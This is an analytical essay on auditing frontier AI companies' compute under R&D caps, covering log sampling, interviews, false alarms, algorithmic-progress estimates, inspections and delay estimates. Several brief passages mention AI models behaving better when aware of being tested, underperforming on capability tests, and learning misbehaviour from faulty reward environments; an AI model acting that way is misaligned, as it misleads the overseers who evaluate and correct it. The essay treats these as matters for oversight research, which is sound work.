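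How well the method works also depends on the rule being enforced. Any sign of training is suspicious under an inference-only rule, but a cap allows some training, and a monitor that has learned to treat training on a given chip as normal will not flag more of it. The method could still work under a cap if the company did its research and served its customers on separate chips, since the auditor could then monitor the customer-serving chips for training. It would probably still miss internal inference that generates training data, because this looks much like serving a customer on current probes.

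### Interviews and whistleblowers

An auditor can check what a job was for by interviewing the people involved. After selecting a job from the log, the auditor can speak separately with the engineer who started it, the manager who approved the compute and someone who used the results. The auditor asks each of them what the team was trying to find out and what it did next, then compares their answers with planning documents, messages and code reviews from the time. If the log describes a job as a safety test but the next model's training plan relies on its results, the company should explain the discrepancy.

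Interviews can work even if nobody intends to expose anything. An engineer who doesn't know that somebody recorded a job as safety research will describe it accurately. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview, include junior staff, and ask about particular jobs rather than whether the company is cheating. If interviews raise d from 50% to 80%, the chance that 30 checks expose a 5% violation rises from 53% to 71%.

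Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie, and whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, the sampling formula gives a 14% chance of at least one report when three people know, 40% when ten know and 92% when fifty know. The real chances are probably lower, because a company would pick its most loyal staff to carry out the violation.

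Large violations are therefore more likely to be detected, as they are with sampling. A hidden frontier training run would involve dozens of engineers over several months, while two or three people could run a restricted model on a few machines without telling anyone else. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping whistleblower programmes narrow and non-public, so that an employee can report a violation to the auditor without making the company's research public.

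### What to do about false alarms

Even an accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. On ordinary, undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If a company declares 10,000 jobs as inference and 100 of them are really training, at those rates the classifier would flag about 99 of the training jobs and 303 of the 9,900 actual inference jobs, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

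The auditor can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that doesn't want to bother its customers. The acceptable number also depends on how easily the auditor can follow up. If a look at the code and a short conversation with the job's owner cleared 95% of the honest jobs, only about 15 of the 303 would need a full investigation.

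Sampling the log also produces false alarms, because honest companies mislabel jobs too. If 1% of a company's compute has the wrong label by accident, 30 thorough checks will find at least one mistake 26% of the time. Mistakes that mostly favour the company are a better sign of cheating than a single mistake. To see this pattern, the auditor also has to check some jobs labelled as R&D, because checking only the other categories would miss any research that the company overreported.

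Kimpson suggests treating an alarm like an "anomaly" under the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An anomaly starts an investigation and is not a finding of guilt. In a compute audit, the company would have to preserve the relevant records and explain the job by a fixed date. The auditor would check the explanation against a different kind of evidence, such as a contract if the alarm came from a power reading, and would examine other jobs with the same owner or dataset. If the evidence supported the explanation, the auditor would record it so that the same harmless job didn't cause another investigation. The published report would list any unexplained alarm as an unresolved discrepancy.

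A company might also refuse to explain. Baker and colleagues note that the rules could make refusing to cooperate a violation, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a state which refuses is hiding something. A compute audit needs a similar rule for missing records. Otherwise, a company that had broken the cap could avoid the penalty by losing the records.

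## What an accurate audit still does not show

Even when every chip is on the list and every hour is in the right category, an audit measures the compute that went into research, not its results. An auditor could confirm that a company spent exactly 19% of its compute on capabilities R&D and still be unable to tell from the log how capable the new models are, whether they are safe, or which of the researchers' ideas worked.

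### A larger model with a lower score

GPT-4.5 and o3, two OpenAI models from early 2025, show how far compute and capability can diverge. GPT-4.5 was unusually large. o3 was a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

One way to compare them is by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its loss over N tokens is

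loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

A lower loss means better prediction. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it reflects only the first stage of training. To measure overall ability, Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The figures below come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

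| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best and almost certainly took more compute to pretrain than o3, but it scored 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A limit on pretraining compute would probably have done the same.

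### Gains that cost little compute

A log records how many GPU-hours each stage of training used, but an hour of one kind of work can improve a model far more than an hour of another. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from later training and from how the models used their time when answering.

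Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, can take even less compute. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of BERT's training compute. In a log, a job like that could look like a minor experiment. The auditor can see both training jobs if the developer also trained the larger model, but only the small one if another company trained it.

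OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on better data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Suppliers' invoices show what the data cost, but not how much it improved the model.

Longer reasoning is harder to account for because it happens after training. If a customer lets a model reason for ten times as long about a hard problem, the log records the extra compute as serving customers, and the model may succeed where it would otherwise have failed. The same weights can therefore have quite different capabilities depending on how much compute goes into each answer.

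Gains like these help explain why single frontier training runs are smaller than many people assumed. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The models below 10²⁶ FLOP include some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold could miss some highly capable models, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run.

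backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on counting compute. The worry is reasonable. Even at Plan A's optimistic bound, the 20,000 undeclared H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. But whoever held those chips would also need Anthropic's data and methods, which took far more compute to develop than any single run. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

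### Safety and research ideas

Compute is an even poorer guide to whether a model is safe. Anthropic gave four recent models an automated test for misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, at 2.67. Models with stronger pretraining behaved better on this test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

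The details of training can matter more than the amount. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training in it can make the model behave worse in general, and Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. The log does not show whether an hour of training took place in a faulty environment or a sound one.

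Research ideas are also hard to audit, even for people who get to see them. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. The precaution is sensible, but the public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

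### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers combine all these improvements in one number. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. (The term usually covers better data as well as better algorithms.) At a rate of 4× a year, a developer could match last year's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Equivalently,

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

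An audit can measure the first factor on the right but not the second.

Most estimates of the second factor come from records of existing models. One approach is to pick a capability level and measure how fast the least compute used to reach it fell over time. Another is to fit a statistical model of compute, capability and release date to data on many AI models. Both approaches need compute figures, which companies rarely publish, and benchmarks that stay useful for years, which few do.

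Experiments avoid some of these problems. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of published training methods and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training roughly 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times per year.

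The sceptical essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several of the other estimates below.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models trained with each year's public data and methods | About 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on training | Small experiments with old and new designs, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2× |
| An earlier Epoch AI study | Compute needed for a fixed level of performance, halving every eight months | 2.8× |
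| Gundlach and colleagues, on inference | The falling cost of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | About 3× |
| GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) | Exam scores of two OpenAI models trained with equal compute | 2–5× |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | An insider's guess | About 4× |
| Epoch AI, in its newsletter | A judgement based on many studies, including later training | About 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |

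The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Six of the seven leave out some or all of the gains from reinforcement learning and other later training, while the 10× guess is meant to include them. The inference estimate measures the cost of running a model, so it provides little evidence about how much compute a developer needs to train one.

The estimates also depend on assumptions. The Epoch AI newsletter's author had earlier published an estimate that treated every company's software as equally good at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that without this assumption the true rate could be up to nine times slower, and the newsletter's author accepts that this objection is potentially devastating. Across all the pretraining studies the newsletter collects, the published ranges run from 1.1× to 300× a year. The high estimates may also be partly due to developers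 tailoring their models to the benchmarks.

There is also a risk of double counting. Suppose a company gets 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys so many more chips that the figure drops to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. An insider could fairly call that a 1.5-fold improvement. But an outsider who had already counted the new chips at 60% would count the same gain twice by including that improvement. The sceptical essay suggests that Amodei's figure may contain a lot of this double counting.

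The same essay tests its view on nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, nearly 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay attributes perhaps a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to engineering. Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is a hundredfold, or about 1.9 times a year. This is close to the rate Patel and Han found by a different method, though the essay's breakdown is only a rough guess and both results concern small models.

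This uncertainty is much larger than any error in the audit's count. Using Epoch AI's interval, a run audited at exactly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be equivalent to anything from 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the previous year's methods. Reducing the audit's error from 6% to zero would hardly narrow that 25-fold range.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the measured progress may not be due to new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP and adding later improvements gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model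 size and the amount of training text.

A company could adopt transformers in 2018, make no further discoveries and train larger models every year. Its advantage over the old design would keep growing, and the usual statistical methods would record that growth as steady algorithmic progress, even though the company changed its algorithm only once and then added more compute.

If most progress works like this, compute audits are more useful than the high estimates suggest, because a company that couldn't enlarge its training runs would also miss the efficiency gains that come with size. Patel and Han's reading of the history partly supports this. They think better model designs helped mainly by preventing the failures that used to spoil large runs, which made it possible to use huge amounts of compute.

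But the 20,000 figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of 10²³, and they left out better data and later training. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. The frontier Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP are also hard to explain by scale alone.

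### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models. OpenAI had tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a common measure for industry-wide safety standards.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the multiple at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

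Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this may not be a sevenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few larger runs. If an accurate audit showed that OpenAI's pretraining hours jumped early in 2026, gw's explanation would look stronger. If they barely rose, most of the improvement must have come from better data or algorithms, but the audit still couldn't distinguish new ideas from old ones that OpenAI was finally using.

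The measurement might also be at fault. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small and that the company may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly and on different data, which makes a pure artefact less likely.

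Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching break in early 2026. METR researchers have tentatively suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering. Improvement in this ability raises benchmark scores even when loss barely changes, so the two measures can speed up at different times.

Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this was an OpenAI trend and that Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. On this view, the rate of improvement in each company's scores roughly doubled once, and Anthropic's recent acceleration might be due more to large-scale reinforcement learning than to AI doing the research. A disclosure that reports all capabilities R&D as one figure wouldn't be enough to test this, but one that listed reinforcement learning separately from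 pretraining would at least show when each company scaled it up.

### What compute still predicts

Compute is a much better guide to capability when the training method stays the same. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) tests formulas that use results from models trained with little compute to predict how often the one trained with the most will solve mathematics or coding problems. One formula needs only each model's pretraining compute. An auditor who had the company's small-run results and knew the size of the planned run could make a similar forecast before the run began. The forecast would be least reliable just after the company changed its methods, when it would also be most needed.

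A company's total R&D compute over a year matters more than the size of any single run. Tadepalli argues that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. McCandlish and Kaplan agree that compute remains essential to AI research even though individual Claude runs are small, since a developer needs it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Their disclosure therefore weakens the case for training-compute thresholds far more than the case for an R&D compute cap. A cap restricts the experiments through which a company improves its algorithms, and an auditor can use an accurate log to check whether the company has kept to it, without knowing how capable any model is.

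### Adding capability tests

Somebody has to test a model to find out how capable it is. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of general capability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would run tests on internal models as well as released ones.

Including internal models makes a large difference. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scores 179.4 on the company's index, while an unreleased model from November scores 186.3. This 6.9-point gap is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and outsiders who tested only released models would have missed it.

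A compute audit can make model evaluations more complete. A company could give evaluators a weaker model and never mention the strongest one, but the audited log lists every large training job and every model that internal users call. The auditor can check that list against the models evaluators received. If a job used 20 million GPU-hours and produced a model that nobody has tested, the company has to explain why.

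Capability scores are also harder to manipulate than loss. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, because customers don't pay for loss and later training can produce the same final model. To make a capability score look worse, the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because it depends on the test data and on how each model splits up text. It may still be useful for tracking one company's models over time.

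Capability tests also have limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Results also depend on test conditions. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, three of its four measures showed one. The fourth, which did not, came from a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI has a similar problem, because it ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

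An auditor should therefore agree on the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of reasoning before testing begins, and publish them with the score. Even then, the score is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because the company's own engineers may get better results by letting the model reason for longer, and a model that recognises the test may perform below its ability.

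## Why rough audits could be enough for a year or two

A compute audit can restrain what a company builds next, while capability tests measure what it has already built. The audit only works if the company has no quick way around the limit, and for the first year or two it probably won't have one. Frontier AI development needs large sites, and the few companies that control most of them already keep detailed logs. Building a site that the auditor doesn't know about takes time, and so does inventing a way to train within the limits. Employees may report violations in the meantime. Even if the auditor misses a few percent of a company's compute, the limit can still cut its research deeply.

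A year or two is also roughly what some supporters of pacing are asking for. Amodei thinks delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if companies spend the time on alignment. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones.

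### Large sites and few owners

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026. Their combined capacity is about 12 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 200,000 each on average. A modest team of inspectors could visit them all within a few months.

But that capacity equals only about 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, and a single training run doesn't need such a large site. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, and most of this year's Claude models took less compute than that to train. A company could train a frontier model at a much smaller site if it were willing to wait longer.

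The premise is stronger for a whole research programme than for a single training run. If a company with a million H100-equivalents would normally use 64% of them for capabilities R&D, and a cap limited that share to 15%, it would have to hide the work of 490,000 chips to undo the cap completely. A secret cluster of 30,000 would allow one extra training run but replace little of the lost research.

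Ownership may also become more concentrated. 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports a forecast by Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028. Patel expects them to account for half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, on chips that do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If he is right, auditing two companies in 2028 would cover more compute than auditing five would have covered at the end of 2025.

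### Inspectors inside the lab

The most ambitious proposal for using companies' existing records is whole-lab inspection, which AI Frontiers published in August 2026. Inspectors would work inside frontier companies with read-only access to code, internal messages, work logs and data on chip use. They could also enter the data centres and question staff. They would see about as much as the company's head of security does.

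According to AI Frontiers, rough audits need no new technology. Companies already save logs of their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. A company could give inspectors access to these systems, and AI agents could search the records for anything a person should look at. The agents could belong to the company, but outside agents would be safer because the company could not control what they reported.

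Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that they couldn't check from a compute total alone. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision or stop the agents from starting training runs. They could also read the datasets used after pretraining and allow only approved subjects, such as medicine or resistance to misuse. AI Frontiers suggests blocking a model's release if this later training has improved its capabilities too much, which would partly make up for the fact that compute audits don't measure results.

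AI Frontiers argues that joint inspections by the United States and China could be enough for "many years of delay", during which the two countries could develop better verification. The evidence for such a long period is thin. The proposal reports no trial and relies on comparisons with nuclear inspections and on the difficulty of hiding a large project from inspectors with this much access. Its main precedent is the two decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads. But a company can change the description of a computing job in seconds, whereas a warhead looks much the same from one visit to the next. Companies also keep job logs to help engineers and track compute, so the logs may not be complete enough for an inspector.

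Still, some of this access already exists. Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. The evaluators check safety practices and help assess alignment, so they would need additional skills and records to account for the company's chips.

### How long it takes to get around an audit

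Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of a compute project adds about a year between starting the project and using the result. If a company began secretly building a rival to the largest data centres when the audit started, it would therefore get little from it in the first year or two. But by the same rule, a site a tenth of the size would be ready about a year sooner, and renting chips in an existing building would be faster still.

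Building a new site is a slow way to evade a cap, though using small sites or rented chips is faster. An auditor should spend the first weeks listing every project already under construction and every cloud contract already signed. Otherwise, a site the company started building the year before could open during the audit without the auditor knowing about it.

**New training methods.** The clearest estimate of how long it would take to develop these concerns checks much stricter than a rough audit. Suppose a government allows a data centre to run finished models but not to train new ones. Three measures might each make training impractical with today's algorithms:

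- accounting for more than 95% of the servers' computation or memory;
- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes;
- rerunning a sample of the declared work closely enough that less than 0.01% of what leaves the servers could be anything else.

Developing algorithms that work despite one of these measures would probably take at least a year, if it is possible at all. This estimate is based on about a week of study and applies only if AI isn't rapidly speeding up the research. Installing the measures might take another year, so a government that began work on them early could have two years to develop something more robust.

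Nobody has yet shown that the measures can meet these standards. Existing prototypes for rerunning work leave about 1% of the output in doubt, 100 times more than the standards allow. Checks that loose might hardly slow training, partly because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. Relying on rough audits for a year therefore depends on tools that are still in development, though some could reach the prototype stage within months.

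The estimate doesn't transfer directly to rough audits, which rely on people reading records. People have one advantage over hardware. An inspector with access to code and plans might notice a company trying to invent a new training method long before the method worked, because the company has to run experiments and assign researchers to them. But a company doesn't need a new method to exceed a compute cap. It can label research as customer service on the first day, so sampling and interviews have to catch mislabeling from the start.

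**Reports from staff.** The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower protections and interviews might be sufficient to verify a domestic rule on compute use if the penalties are harsh enough, though it would still prefer auditors inside the companies. Whistleblowing is less likely to expose a short violation than a long one. If ten people each have a 5% chance of reporting a violation within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40% over the year but only about 12% over the first three months. The auditor should therefore begin interviewing staff as soon as a cap takes effect, rather than wait for someone to come forward.

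### How much delay a cap could buy

Dean and Larsen's rough estimate is that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. (An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.) They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

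The estimate assumes that the cap starts in January and that companies move their compute to other uses as planned. It also depends on how soon AI would otherwise automate the research. In the group's own forecasts, reported by Lifland and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can fully automate AI research is May 2027, and the other authors' medians are later in 2027. A cap that starts only a few months before that date has much less ordinary progress to slow.

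A different model allows a rough comparison. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study how the length of task that AI can complete depends on compute. Their measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

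yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F is a function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much additional experiments help. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. Given that history, the equations imply that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast.

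Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share a training method but differ in compute. After they allowed for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single slope for compute explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons. Correcting for the balance between model size and training data raised that share to 95%. But the test covered only two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

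They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows around 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. The delay would be seven years for 80% reliability. Over so many years, small changes in compute growth make a large difference.

A cap on R&D's share of compute has a different effect, since it cuts research compute once and then lets it grow again as the company buys chips. In the same model, such a cut eventually delays every later milestone by

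delay in years = ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of compute).

The table applies this to a company that would otherwise use 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D. The lower growth rate is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI's stock of compute, and the higher one is the recent growth in Anthropic's compute spending.

| Yearly growth in compute | R&D really at 15% | R&D really at 21% | R&D really at 25% |
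|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 4× | 1.0 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |

These delays are the time the company needs to buy enough chips to restore its research compute to its old level. After that, progress continues at its former speed, a year or two behind schedule, unless the regulator tightens the cap. The full delay takes some months to appear because algorithms the company has already developed keep their value.

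Hiding six percentage points of research would recover roughly three to five months of the delay, and hiding even ten points would leave most of it in place. On this model, an auditor who misses that much could still enforce a useful slowdown.

The results fit Dean and Larsen's figure of a year surprisingly well, but this only weakly confirms it. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of experimental compute always holds back research, which rules out the explosion driven by AI labour that Dean and Larsen are trying to delay. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, so the steady trend behind the Whitfill model may also have ended.

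Short deployment lags would gain less time. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei has proposed would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes that the lag starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gets a similar result from the AI Futures Project's model. It calculates that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. To gain a whole year from waiting alone, a regulator would need a much longer wait.

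### Auditing a company and auditing a state

All of this is easier if the audited party is a company, because a company can't order its suppliers to lie for it. Its employees can also report it to a government that has power over it. The AI Futures Project believes embedded auditors backed by government enforcement should be enough for domestic rules. It doubts that companies would physically tamper with the machines in their own data centres to defeat software checks.

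A state can instruct several companies to keep the same secret, give false records to inspectors and treat a whistleblower as a spy. Its engineers may also have years of experience breaking into other countries' equipment. A method that catches a manager who labels a training run as customer service might not catch a security agency that has planned the deception from the beginning.

Intelligence agencies' past estimates of assets that other states hid, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of about 15%. The same error for China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be 420,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform more than 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Chips may be easier to count than missiles because so few factories make them, but the comparison suggests that a margin of six points would be optimistic for audits between states.

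AI Frontiers argues that whole-lab inspection could still work between the United States and China. Each country would send inspectors to the other's companies, and the leading chip producers would hand over detailed production and sales records. Critics usually object that foreign inspectors would learn trade secrets, but AI Frontiers replies that inspections would change little because spies, departing employees and published research already reveal most of them. This reply may underestimate the harm to a company that has kept its best methods secret. It also makes the proposal harder to combine with Amodei's call for tighter security.

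AI Frontiers proposes that if either country refused access, the other would fall back on pressure, such as export controls on chips and disruption of the rival's AI projects. This might slow the rival down, but it wouldn't show an auditor what the rival was doing.

A simpler rule would give inspectors less to verify. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres. Inspectors and satellites would check that the data centres stayed off, and they could restart once verification tools improved. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that, without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its GPUs for a time.

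A full shutdown would be much easier for inspectors to check than a 15% cap. A large data centre that is supposed to be off shouldn't draw megawatts of power or release the heat of 100,000 working chips. A rough international audit might therefore be good enough for a shutdown, even if it couldn't verify how an operating company divides its compute. But a shutdown would be hugely disruptive, because customers would lose access to the models running on those chips. Inspectors would also still have to search for hidden sites.

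An international agreement would also take longer to arrange. The US government can choose auditors for American companies alone, but the United States and China would have to agree on who the auditors are and what they may see. But the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades, compared with a year or so from domestic rules.

### What could use up the time

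The most serious threat to a two-year estimate is AI research done by AI. If models can design new training methods or find weaknesses in an audit, work that would otherwise take a company a year might take weeks. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that once an intelligence explosion has begun, even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long.

A disclosure every two weeks would then be far too slow. If AI made research ten times as fast, a company could do work that used to take 20 weeks between two reports, before the auditor had begun to investigate. Daily access to the logs would help, but people would still have to interpret them.

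An R&D cap offers some protection because it also covers the compute used to run AI agents that do research. It limits the number of agents and experiments, which delays the conditions that would make the audit unreliable. The cap helps most if it begins before AI has automated the research. Once a small amount of compute can support rapid progress, a hidden 6% becomes much more dangerous, and estimates of delay based on today's research no longer apply.

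Setting up the audit also takes time. In August, the AI Futures Project argued that the government could require American companies to slow down with almost no further preparation. This claim is most plausible for a crude temporary rule, such as allowing only inference for outside customers. An audit that sorts a company's research into categories needs more preparation.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and was working with them by the end of November. A few months may therefore be enough to reach the first access agreements with a willing company. An unwilling company could negotiate for much longer, or produce records too disorganised to use. Under SB 27, independent verification would begin only in October 2028, so most of a two-year window could pass without a proper audit. Governments could avoid much of this delay by choosing auditors and testing the process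 before any cap takes effect, as the AI Futures Project recommends.

The remaining difficulty is competition from abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in capabilities by four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead suggests because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so slowing the American companies would also slow the Chinese ones.

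The American lead in computing power is much larger. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has acquired 72% of new AI compute worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are less capable. There is a similar gap between the largest sites. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

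In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that this advantage gives the US room to slow down. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If both labs used 64% of their compute for R&D, and then only the American lab cut its share to 15%, it would have 82% as much research compute as the Chinese lab. Parrack's estimates imply that its research would then be about 90% as fast. A four-month lead would shrink by a little over a month a year. Capping the American lab's R&D share at about 18% instead would make the two labs' research equally fast.

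Parrack also suggests that careful development may slow a company down less than it appears to. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A company that avoided such setbacks might recover some of the time it spent being careful.

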